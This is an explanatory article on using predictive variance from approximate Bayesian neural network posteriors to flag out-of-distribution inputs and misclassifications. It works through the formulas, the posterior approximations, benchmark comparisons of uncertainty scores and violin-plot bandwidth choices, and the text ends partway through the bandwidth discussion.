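# Predictive variance from approximate Bayesian posteriors as a signal for out-of-distribution inputs and misclassifications

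## What is predictive variance, and why might it rise on unfamiliar inputs?

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, whereas an ordinary network keeps a single value for each. Each set of weights drawn from that distribution gives its own prediction for the same input, and the variance of those predictions measures how much they differ. Researchers use this predictive variance as a warning signal. A high value may mean that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), that is, drawn from a different distribution than the training data, or that it is in-distribution (ID) but the predicted label is likely to be wrong. A score that detects one of these conditions can miss the other.

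Ordinary classifiers need such a signal because they assign every input to one of their known classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which also returns a value for a picture of a pizza. The value can be extreme. If the pizza's "dog" logit is 5 points above its "cat" logit, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.993.

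### Averaging over weights

Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training data well and discards the rest. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weights w are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the training labels D under those weights:

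p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior. Weights that give the training labels a high probability gain weight in it, and weights that fit badly lose it. To predict a label y for an input x, one averages the network's output over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so people draw weights from an approximate posterior, a tractable distribution that stands in for the exact one. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) describes drawing a set of weights, running the network on the input, storing the output, repeating these steps, and averaging the outputs. The more the outputs differ from one another, the higher the uncertainty.

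Predictive variance puts a number on that disagreement. Let p₁, …, p_S be the probabilities that S draws of the weights give to one class, and let p̄ be their mean. Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, compute

predictive variance = (p₁² + … + p_S²) / S − p̄²

Each class has its own variance, so flagging an input also requires a rule for reducing these variances to a single score. Däubener and Fischer report the largest variance across the classes; another option is to sum them. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. One can also compute the variance of the logits, which has no upper limit and is not comparable to the variance of the probabilities.

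### Two quantities with nearly the same name

In ordinary statistics "posterior predictive variance" means something larger, namely the variance of the next observation itself, given the data so far. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, split it into parts. Their simplest case is a normal variable with known variance σ² and unknown mean, where the prior on the mean has variance τ². After n observations, the next one has variance

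σ² + σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²)

The σ² term is the scatter that would remain even if the true mean were known, and the other term comes from not knowing the mean. With σ² = τ² = 1, the total variance is 2 before any data and 1.01 after 99 observations, because the second term falls from 1 to 0.01 while σ² stays at 1.

A class label splits in the same way. Write θ for the probability of a class, which changes from one draw of weights to the next, and code the label as 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Then, as Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) show in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*,

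variance of the label = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

Predictive variance, in the sense that matters for flagging inputs, is the variance of θ alone.

Suppose the average probability of "cat" is 0.5 for each of two pictures. For the first, every draw of the weights gives 0.5. For the second, half the draws give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The variance of the label is 0.25 for both pictures because it depends only on the average probability. The predictive variance depends on how much the draws differ, so it is 0 for the first picture and 0.2025 for the second.

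Researchers call the average of θ(1 − θ) aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the labels that would remain even if one knew the right model. For example, a photograph may be too blurry to show what is in it. The variance of θ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and which more training data can reduce. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, someone who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes were still possible. Sale and colleagues point out that a network with a single set of weights cannot express epistemic uncertainty. Such a network produces only one θ for each input, so there is no variance to measure.

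The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the apparent randomness would be missing knowledge. The spread over weights covers only part of a modeller's uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) note in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that it leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong form altogether.

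### How data shrink the variance

A case with no inputs shows the mechanism. Suppose we estimate an unknown class probability, like the bias of a coin, starting from a flat prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If S of N observations belong to the class, the formulas in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) reduce to a posterior mean of m = (S + 1) / (N + 2) and a posterior variance of m(1 − m) / (N + 3).

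| Observations | Mean of the class probability | Variance of the class probability | Variance of the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25/3 = 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 1, in the class | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.22 |
| 98, half in the class | 0.50 | 0.25/101 = 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 98, all in the class | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The best estimate of the class probability is 0.5 both before any data and after 98 evenly split observations, and in both cases the next label is as unpredictable as it can be. Only the variance of the class probability changes, falling by a factor of about 34. A flag for unfamiliar inputs relies on this drop in variance as data accumulate.

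The variance of a probability depends on its mean as well as on the amount of evidence. In the two cases with 98 observations, the variance is about 25 times smaller when all the observations fall in the class. An ambiguous input therefore gets a somewhat higher variance than a clear-cut one, even when there is plenty of data for both. If every draw of the weights gives a probability near 1, the variance will be tiny however little data there was.

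With few observations, the prior also strongly affects the mean and variance. Grefsrud and colleagues consider a prior concentrated near 0 and 1 instead of a flat one. In the limit, a single observation moves the mean to 1, and the same formulas give a variance of 0. Under the flat prior, that observation moves the mean only to 0.67.

### Distance from the data

A classifier has inputs, and so the question becomes how much a training example in one place should count as evidence about another. A Gaussian process gives an explicit answer. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel fixes how strongly the values at two inputs x and x′ vary together. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the idea with a common kernel that depends only on the distance between the inputs:

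k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ sets how far a training example's influence reaches. The function's values at two close inputs have a covariance near 1, so knowing one nearly determines the other. The covariance falls toward 0 as the inputs move apart, so data at one input give almost no information about the function's value at a distant one.

With a single training example the variance is easy to work out. Let ℓ = 1 and let the observed value carry a little noise, with variance 0.01. At distance d from the example, the variance of the function's value is 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01. That is 0.01 at the example itself, 0.64 at distance 1, 0.98 at distance 2 and practically 1 at distance 3, which is where it stood before any data. Training has pushed the variance down in one neighbourhood and left it alone everywhere else. The observed value does not enter the formula, only its location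 does. (These are variances of a function's value, which behaves more like a logit than like a probability.)

Something similar can happen in classification. Grefsrud and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on two-dimensional data with two overlapping classes, whose tails began at a radius of roughly 20 to 30. At radii between 700 and 1,000, its class probabilities stayed near 0.5 with appropriately high uncertainty, though the neural networks in the same study mostly did not behave this way. But when the two classes had identical distributions, the Gaussian process's uncertainty far from the data was close to 0. The output scale of a Gaussian process's kernel is usually fitted to the data, and in the main experiment the fitted scale shrank as the training set grew. A small output scale may also explain the low uncertainty with identical classes, since it leaves little variance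 anywhere.

Training a neural network penalises bad predictions on the training inputs but doesn't directly constrain predictions elsewhere. A large network has many weight settings that fit the training data about equally well. If these settings agree on in-distribution inputs, predictive variance will be low there, and if they disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, it will be high enough there to flag those inputs as unfamiliar.

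D'Angelo and Henning say the whole method depends on the assumption that epistemic uncertainty will be high for points outside the training distribution. Jospin and colleagues treat this as given, but Bayes' theorem does not guarantee it. If a model has only two candidate functions and the data rule one out, no disagreement remains at any input. How much disagreement remains away from the data depends on the prior and the network's architecture.

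### Correct, incorrect and out-of-distribution

Testing a variance flag requires sorting inputs into groups and checking whether the variance differs between them. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, use three groups: correctly classified in-distribution (ID) inputs, misclassified ID inputs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Misclassification detection compares misclassified ID inputs with correctly classified ones, while OOD detection compares OOD inputs with all ID inputs and so treats misclassified ID inputs as ones to accept. Someone deciding only whether to act on a prediction would reject both misclassified and OOD inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, score classifiers on that basis, counting every accepted OOD input as a failure.

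That last rule makes sense when the OOD inputs belong to classes absent from the network's training data. Xia and Bouganis define OOD this narrowly, giving the example of a car shown to a classifier for types of pets. Every prediction on such an input is wrong, because the network can only output classes it was trained on.

However, a different distribution does not have to include new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates semantic shift, where the test images come only from new classes, from covariate shift, where the images change but the classes stay the same, as when a sketch of a dog replaces a photograph of one. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the right answer and the network may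 well give it. A meerkat and a house number belong to neither class. The meerkat is near OOD, which resembles the training data, and the house number is far OOD, which does not. High variance on the unfamiliar ape would correctly flag an OOD input, but it would be a false alarm for someone looking for errors if the network classified the ape correctly.

The reasons to expect high variance also differ between OOD inputs and ID errors. On an OOD input, we expect high variance because there is no training data nearby, so different draws of the weights can give different predictions. An ID error can arise for the same reason, in a part of the training distribution with little data. It can also arise because the classes overlap. All the draws may then give the predicted class a probability of 0.55, and the prediction will be wrong 45% of the time despite having almost no variance. For a given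 amount of data, variance is larger near 0.5 than near 0 or 1, which helps somewhat in detecting these errors, but with enough data it becomes small there too.

A change in training can make a network better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but worse at detecting its own misclassifications. Li and colleagues found this outside the Bayesian setting, using scores that involved no variance over weights. They trained two copies of a standard image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one with ordinary training and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix network was better than the ordinary one at telling CIFAR-100 photographs from handwritten digits, but worse at telling its own errors on CIFAR-100 from its correct predictions.

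## How is the variance computed from an approximate posterior?

Most approximations supply S random draws of the weights. One runs the network on the input with each draw, computes the variance of each class's probability, and reduces these variances to one score. Here are four draws for one picture, from a classifier with three classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
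| Draw 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Draw 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Draw 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 |

The variance of the predicted class, "cat", is 0.01, the maximum over classes is 0.0275, and the sum is 0.065. With two classes, these three scores would rank inputs in the same order, because the probabilities add up to one and so have equal variances. With more classes, the rankings can differ. The draws above differ mostly in their probabilities for "dog" and "fox". That hardly matters for catching errors, since the chance that "cat" is right depends only on the probabilities for "cat". For OOD detection, the sum seems the safer choice, because disagreement in any class could be a sign of unfamiliarity and the maximum doesn't reflect how many classes have high variance.

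Papers also use different divisors. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide by S − 1 instead of S, which would make every variance in the table a third larger. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs, but a threshold chosen with one divisor is wrong for the other.

### Where the draws come from

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training adjusts both to minimise

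KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

where q is the approximate posterior. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the prior. The second rewards weights that fit the training labels. To draw a weight, one computes μ + σε with fresh standard normal noise ε. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, trained image classifiers this way with two adjustments. He multiplied the divergence term by 0.1, and for one network he multiplied the standard deviations in the linear layer by 100 at prediction time, to get more variation. That second step multiplies the layer's weight variances by 10,000, so the absolute size of the resulting variance means little, and only comparisons between inputs are informative.

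Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs no new training method. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally disable it for prediction. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as variational inference. A sample from the approximate posterior for a layer is a fixed weight matrix with the weights of random units set to zero, so sampling is identical to applying dropout. Running the network repeatedly with dropout left on therefore uses a new posterior sample each time.

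The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It treats the log posterior around the trained weights w* as a quadratic, which makes the posterior a Gaussian centred on w*. Where the posterior is sharply curved, the Gaussian is narrow. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give the usual form of its covariance Σ:

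Σ⁻¹ = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ) + S₀⁻¹

Σₙ is a sum over the training examples, J(xₙ) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and S₀ is the prior covariance. Each training example adds precision in the directions of weight space that affect its logits. With a single weight, a prior variance of 1 and 100 examples that each add 0.25 to the precision, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04. In directions that affect no training example's logits, the variance stays at its prior value.

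For a network with a million weights, the full matrix has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each. Practitioners therefore keep only the diagonal, keep only one compressed (Kronecker-factored) block per layer, or restrict the approximation to the last layer.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian, but estimates it from weights recorded during training. Once the network has nearly converged, SWAG continues training and records the weights at intervals. The mean of these weights becomes the mean of the Gaussian, and their scatter determines the covariance, usually as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank matrix.

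A deep ensemble is made by training the whole network several times from different random starting weights. Each trained network counts as one draw, so no Gaussian is needed. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats such an ensemble as an approximate posterior and adds a local distribution around each member, so draws vary both between members and around each one.

### Do ensembles and dropout count as Bayesian?

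*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues against the usual objection to ensembles, which is that they were not derived from a prior and Bayes' theorem. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles both average predictions over a handful of weight settings. In a Bayesian network this average approximates an integral over the posterior, whereas an ensemble's distribution consists of exactly those few settings, so its average is exact. The paper links the two methods through empirical Bayes, in which the data help to choose the prior.

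*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) recasts training as an optimisation over probability distributions instead of single weight vectors, and derives both ensembles and variational methods within that framework. Without offering such a proof, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) calls ensembles a simple and effective way to approximate Bayesian inference and computes epistemic uncertainty directly from the ensemble members.

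Dropout has a variational derivation, but critics dispute what it approximates. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that its distribution always has several separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one. The dropout rate, which controls the distribution, is an arbitrary choice. In a model with a single weight m that dropout removes with probability r, the output for input x has variance r(1 − r)m²x². This formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so more data can change the variance only by changing m, whereas a posterior variance should shrink as evidence accumulates.

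Däubener and Fischer describe dropout networks, ensembles and Bayesian networks as mixtures of networks. Dropout networks and ensembles are finite mixtures trained by maximum likelihood, and Bayesian networks are infinite mixtures trained by variational inference. When Däubener and Fischer trained an infinite mixture by maximum likelihood instead, its predictive variance increased. So the training objective affects the variance even if the form of the mixture stays the same.

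Apart from the divisor, the variance is computed the same way under either view, but its interpretation changes. If the five members of an ensemble are the approximate posterior, the right divisor is 5 and the variance has no sampling error. If they are a sample from all the networks that training could have produced, the right divisor is 4 and the variance is a very noisy estimate, because it comes from only five draws.

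### Variance without sampling

For a Gaussian posterior there is a way to get the variance of the logits by algebra. Replace the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

Here f is the vector of logits. The expansion is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. Its first term is the same for every draw, so all the variation comes from the second. If w has mean w* and covariance Σ, then

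covariance of the logits = E[J(w − w*)(w − w*)ᵀJᵀ] = J Σ Jᵀ

The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each logit, and its trace is their sum. For example, a single logit might have derivatives 1 and 2 with respect to two weights whose variances are 0.04 and 0.01. If the weights are independent, the logit variance is 1² × 0.04 + 2² × 0.01 = 0.08. If they have a covariance of −0.01, the cross term subtracts 0.04 and the variance is 0.04. A diagonal approximation with the same weight variances ignores the covariance and would give 0.08, twice the correct value. One can estimate the variances of the probabilities by drawing logits from this Gaussian and passing them through softmax.

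Immer and colleagues argue that predictions should also use the linearised network. The covariance formula given above for the Laplace approximation ignores the network's second derivatives, so it is exact only if the network is linear in its weights. In their toy example, the labels switch from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and the model's logit is 5·tanh(wx + b). The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and gives some probability to negative slopes, which the true posterior rules out. When a negative slope is drawn, the original network swaps the predicted labels. Part of the variance then comes from the Gaussian's poor fit to the posterior rather than from missing data.

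On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original network had 22% test accuracy when its predictions were averaged over weights drawn from the Laplace posterior. The linearised network had 81% accuracy with the same draws, about the same as the trained network without averaging. In a two-dimensional example, the linearised network's epistemic variance grew away from the data, while its aleatoric variance was concentrated at the boundary between the classes.

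Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, go further and remove the variance on the training data altogether. A large network has more weights than training constraints, so moving the weights in some directions v leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order, meaning J(xₙ)v = 0 for every training input xₙ. Miani and colleagues collect an orthonormal basis of these directions in a matrix U and set Σ = UUᵀ/α, where α is the prior precision. Since J(xₙ)U = 0, the variance J Σ Jᵀ of the linearised network is exactly zero at every training input. In the original network this holds only to first order, for small changes in the weights.

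Their example is a quadratic with three coefficients and two observations. Suppose the observations are at x = 0 and x = 1. To keep the predictions there unchanged, the constant term must stay fixed, and any increase in the coefficient of x must come with an equal decrease in the coefficient of x². With α = 1, the variance at x is (x − x²)²/2, which is 0 at both observations, 0.03 halfway between them, 2 at x = 2 and 18 at x = 3.

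The variance is positive at a new input if the derivatives at that input are not a combination of those at the training inputs. Miani and colleagues conclude that OOD inputs are guaranteed to have higher variance than the training data. However, a fresh in-distribution (ID) test image usually meets the same condition, so its variance is positive too. The guarantee therefore does not establish that the variance separates OOD inputs from fresh ID inputs, which a useful flag has to do.

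In the ordinary linearised Laplace approximation, the variance stays positive even on the training data. Miani and colleagues treat the curvature of the loss as the identity matrix and show that the variance at a training input, summed over the O outputs, is at least Oγ²/(γ² + α), where γ is the smallest singular value of the stacked training derivatives. They expect diagonal and block approximations to have even more variance there, because their samples generally move the weights in directions that change the training predictions.

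U is too big to store for a large network, so the method draws weights by alternating projections. It starts from random noise and splits the training data into batches. For each batch, it removes the part of the noise that would change that batch's predictions. Correcting for one batch can undo the correction for another, so the method sweeps over the data repeatedly until the remaining noise changes almost none of the predictions. Each sweep takes about as much compute as one training epoch, but the resulting draw can be reused for every test input. Miani and colleagues applied this method to vision transformers with 28 million weights.

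The summed variance also equals (‖J‖² − ‖JV‖²)/α, where the columns of V span the parameter directions that the training data determine. Sketched Lanczos, a companion algorithm from the same group, stores a compressed version of V and uses the difference ‖J‖² − ‖JV‖² as an OOD score.

### Variance, entropy and mutual information

The draws also provide other scores. To see how they relate to variance, start with the split of the label's variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, which takes two lines to derive. Let p be the probability of one class across draws and p̄ its mean. Then

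E[p(1 − p)] = p̄ − E[p²]

Var(p) = E[p²] − p̄²

Adding the two lines cancels E[p²] and leaves

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Entropy gives a parallel split. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 if one class has probability 1 and highest if all the classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual draws leaves the mutual information, which, like the variance, is 0 if all the draws agree. Here are two inputs with two classes each and entropies in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

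| Draws of p | Mean | E[p(1 − p)] | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 equally often | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Predictive entropy is the same for both inputs. Variance and mutual information separate them.

Toure and Stephens make the connection between variance and mutual information explicit with a second-order expansion of the entropy:

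mutual information ≈ ½ Σ Var(pₖ) / p̄ₖ

So mutual information is roughly a weighted sum of the class variances, with more weight on less probable classes. For the second input in the table, the formula gives 0.32, while the exact value is 0.37. The approximate and exact values ranked 7,948 retinal photographs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

With two classes, the approximation simplifies to Var(p) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)), which is half the epistemic share of the label's variance. An input with a small Var(p) can therefore still score high if most of its label variance is epistemic.

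### When softmax hides disagreement

Because E[p(1 − p)] cannot be negative, the decomposition implies that Var(p) is at most p̄(1 − p̄). A class with a mean probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099, however much its logit varies across draws. The bound is equally small for mean probabilities near 1.

Softmax is steep around a probability of 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1, where it compresses differences between logits. The same spread in the logits can therefore give very different variances in the probabilities. Suppose a two-class network's logit is the difference between its two class scores, and three draws give logits of 8, 12 and 16. Their variance is 10.7, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.99966, 0.999994 and 0.9999999, with a variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Logits of −4, 0 and 4 also have a variance of 10.7, but their probabilities are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, with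 a variance of 0.15, which is more than six million times larger.

Whether this is a fault depends on the use. For detecting errors, a low score for the first input seems reasonable, because every draw favours the same label with near certainty. For OOD detection, the wide spread of logits might be the only sign that the input is unfamiliar, and the variance of the probabilities does not reflect that spread.

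The variance of raw logits can be large even when the predictions are identical, because adding the same number to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one posterior draw gives two classes the logits 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11, each logit has a variance of 25, but both draws give the same probabilities. Computing the variance of the differences between logits avoids this problem.

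### Scores compared on the same posterior

Researchers can hold the draws fixed and compare only the scores. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derived three of them from one recipe, in which epistemic uncertainty is the loss one would expect to save by learning the true class probabilities before predicting. Each choice of loss gives a different score:

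- Log loss gives mutual information.
- Brier loss, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual label, gives the predictive variance summed over classes.
- Zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, gives a measure of label disagreement that is 0 whenever all the draws have the same top class.

The experiment used a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with three posterior approximations and tested on three OOD sets: CIFAR-100 (photographs), Places365 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The figures are AUROCs, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one.

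| OOD set | Approximation | Mutual information | Summed variance | Label disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
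| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information scored higher than summed variance in all nine rows, but only by 0.004 to 0.013. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised scores by more than that on every OOD set. Label disagreement did much worse, presumably because it discards how confident each draw is.

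Hofman and colleagues argue that expected error is a better score for detecting misclassifications than variance or mutual information. Expected error is one minus the highest averaged probability, and ranking by it is the best way to withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong. It includes aleatoric uncertainty, which variance leaves out. The proof assumes that the averaged probabilities are accurate, so variance could still add information when the posterior is poor.

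The benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, is consistent with this. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single network without posterior draws was highly competitive at abstaining on inputs it would misclassify, but a deep ensemble was clearly better at detecting far OOD inputs.

Raina tested whether disagreement between logits works better than mutual information. He took the predicted class's logit zᵢ from each of 500 draws, replaced negative values with a tiny positive number, and divided each by the total to get ηᵢ. His main score is 1/Σηᵢ², which equals the number of draws if all the logits are the same and falls as they spread out, so a low score indicates an OOD input. The next table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the percentage of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. MNIST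 consists of handwritten digits and FashionMNIST of clothing.

| ID and OOD data | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.958 (28.6%) | 0.988 (6.0%) | 0.981 (8.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.948 (33.6%) | 0.967 (21.6%) | 0.968 (16.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.898 (53.5%) | 0.903 (50.7%) | 0.898 (44.4%) |

Logit disagreement missed fewer OOD inputs than mutual information did in all three pairs. The results were mixed against predictive entropy, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

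Part of the gain may come from the mean of the logits rather than from disagreement. With M draws, Raina's score equals M / (1 + variance/mean²), using the variance and mean of the logits. An input with low logits therefore looks more suspicious than one with high logits and the same variance, and low maximum logits are already a known sign of OOD inputs in ordinary networks. Comparing the score with the plain variance of the logits would help to settle this.

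Toure and Stephens compared summed variance with their own score, which divides each class's variance by twice its mean before summing. One test used FashionMNIST as ID data and KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.710 for summed variance, 0.724 for mutual information and 0.735 for their score. Using one class at a time gave AUROCs between 0.537 and 0.683, which supports summing over classes for OOD detection.

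In the other test, the network predicted deaths in intensive care, and newborns were the OOD group. The three scores ranked in the same order, with AUROCs of 0.778, 0.802 and 0.815. Summed variance had the lowest AUROC even though its mean rose the most, to 1.71 times the ID mean. In both groups, most variances were near zero, with a long tail of high values, so the groups overlapped a lot despite the large difference in means. With a deep ensemble on the same hospital data, the three AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.750, 0.752 and 0.753.

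Dividing by the mean made a much bigger difference when only some of the classes mattered. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network to grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, where the two severe grades call for treatment. They withheld the most uncertain images and counted how many of the remaining severe cases the network had classified as safe. Averaged over all withholding levels, this error rate was

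- 0.436 with mutual information,
- 0.457 with variance summed over all the grades,
- 0.650 with variance summed over the severe grades only,
- 0.327 with the same severe-grade variances after dividing each by twice its mean.

The most severe grade had an average probability of about 0.06, so its maximum possible variance was usually low. Summing the variances over all grades largely avoids this problem, but raw variance is a poor signal for monitoring a rare class on its own.

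These rankings also depend on the posterior. In the retinal task, the larger of the two normalised severe-grade variances was the best score with the variational network, at 0.285. With MC dropout, it was at 0.419, barely better than mutual information at 0.425.

### Sampling error and cost

A variance estimated from S draws is noisier than a mean estimated from the same draws. If the draws are roughly normal, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(S − 1)), which is 71% for 5 draws, 26% for 30, 20% for 50 and 6% for 500. Toure and Stephens used 30, 50 or 512 draws depending on the task. This noise makes the ranking of inputs less accurate, so a score usually looks less useful than it would with the posterior's exact variance.

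Rare disagreement between weight settings takes more draws to detect. Suppose 2% of the posterior's weight settings give an input a completely different label. With 30 draws, there is a 55% chance that none of these settings are sampled, and the computed variance will then be almost zero. With 500 draws, this will practically never happen.

Each draw costs one run of the network. The runs for MC dropout can in principle happen in parallel, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited resources may have to do them one after another, which makes MC dropout clearly slower than a single prediction. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) puts ensembles on a par with the other approximations in the cost of predicting. The larger differences arise before prediction:

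| Approximation | Cost before prediction | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | None beyond ordinary dropout training | S runs |
| Mean-field variational inference | Training with two numbers per weight | S runs |
| Laplace | Ordinary training, then computing the curvature over the training data | S runs, or the derivatives of every logit if linearised |
| SWAG | Ordinary training plus extra epochs | S runs |
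| Deep ensemble | One full training per member, with all members stored | One run per member |
| Projected posterior | Ordinary training, then repeated sweeps over the training data for each draw | S linearised runs |

According to Immer and colleagues, naively making S draws from a linearised network with C classes takes C times as much computation as with the original network, because each logit needs its own derivatives. Drawing the logits directly from their Gaussian avoids recomputing those derivatives for every draw.

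## What does a violin plot of variances show, and what can it hide?

A violin plot is one way to compare variances across the groups of test inputs. It draws one shape per group along a shared variance axis, wide where many of the group's inputs fall and narrow where few do.

In *Violin Plots*, Hintze and Nelson (1998) introduced the violin plot as an extension of the box plot, which has a box between the quartiles and a mark at the median. They sampled 10,000 values from each of three distributions with the same median and quartiles. The box plots for the two-peaked and flat distributions looked alike, but the violin plots clearly showed the two peaks.

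The width of the violin at a value x is an estimate of the density there:

d(x) = (number of values between x − h/2 and x + h/2) / (n h)

Here n is the number of values in the group and h is the width of the interval. If 30 of 100 variances lie in an interval of width 0.01 around x, the density is 30 / (100 × 0.01) = 30. A density can exceed 1 because only the area under the curve has to equal 1. Hintze and Nelson computed the density on a fine grid and joined the results into a curve. They drew the curve on both sides of a thin box plot with a circle at the median. The second side repeats the first to make the shape easier to see.

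Current software usually replaces the interval with a smooth bump:

f(x) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is normally the standard Gaussian curve, so each data value xᵢ contributes a bell curve with area 1/n and standard deviation h, the bandwidth. The outline of the violin is the sum of these curves. If h is too small, the outline breaks up into spikes around individual values, and if it is too large, separate peaks merge.

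### Choosing the bandwidth

Hintze and Nelson recommended at least about 30 values and an interval between 10% and 40% of the data's range. Such an interval is too coarse for most variances. If the largest variance is 0.2 and most are below 0.001, even the narrowest recommended interval is 0.02, 20 times as wide as the region containing most of the data.

Automatic rules can choose very different bandwidths for skewed data. By default, the Python library seaborn multiplies the standard deviation of a group of n points by n^(−1/5). The default rule for *geom violin* in R's ggplot2 multiplies 0.9 n^(−1/5) by the smaller of the standard deviation and the interquartile range divided by 1.34. If the variances of 9,900 correct predictions have a standard deviation of 0.03 and an interquartile range of 0.004, the bandwidth is 0.0048 in seaborn and 0.0004 in ggplot2. The seaborn bandwidth is larger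 than the interquartile range.

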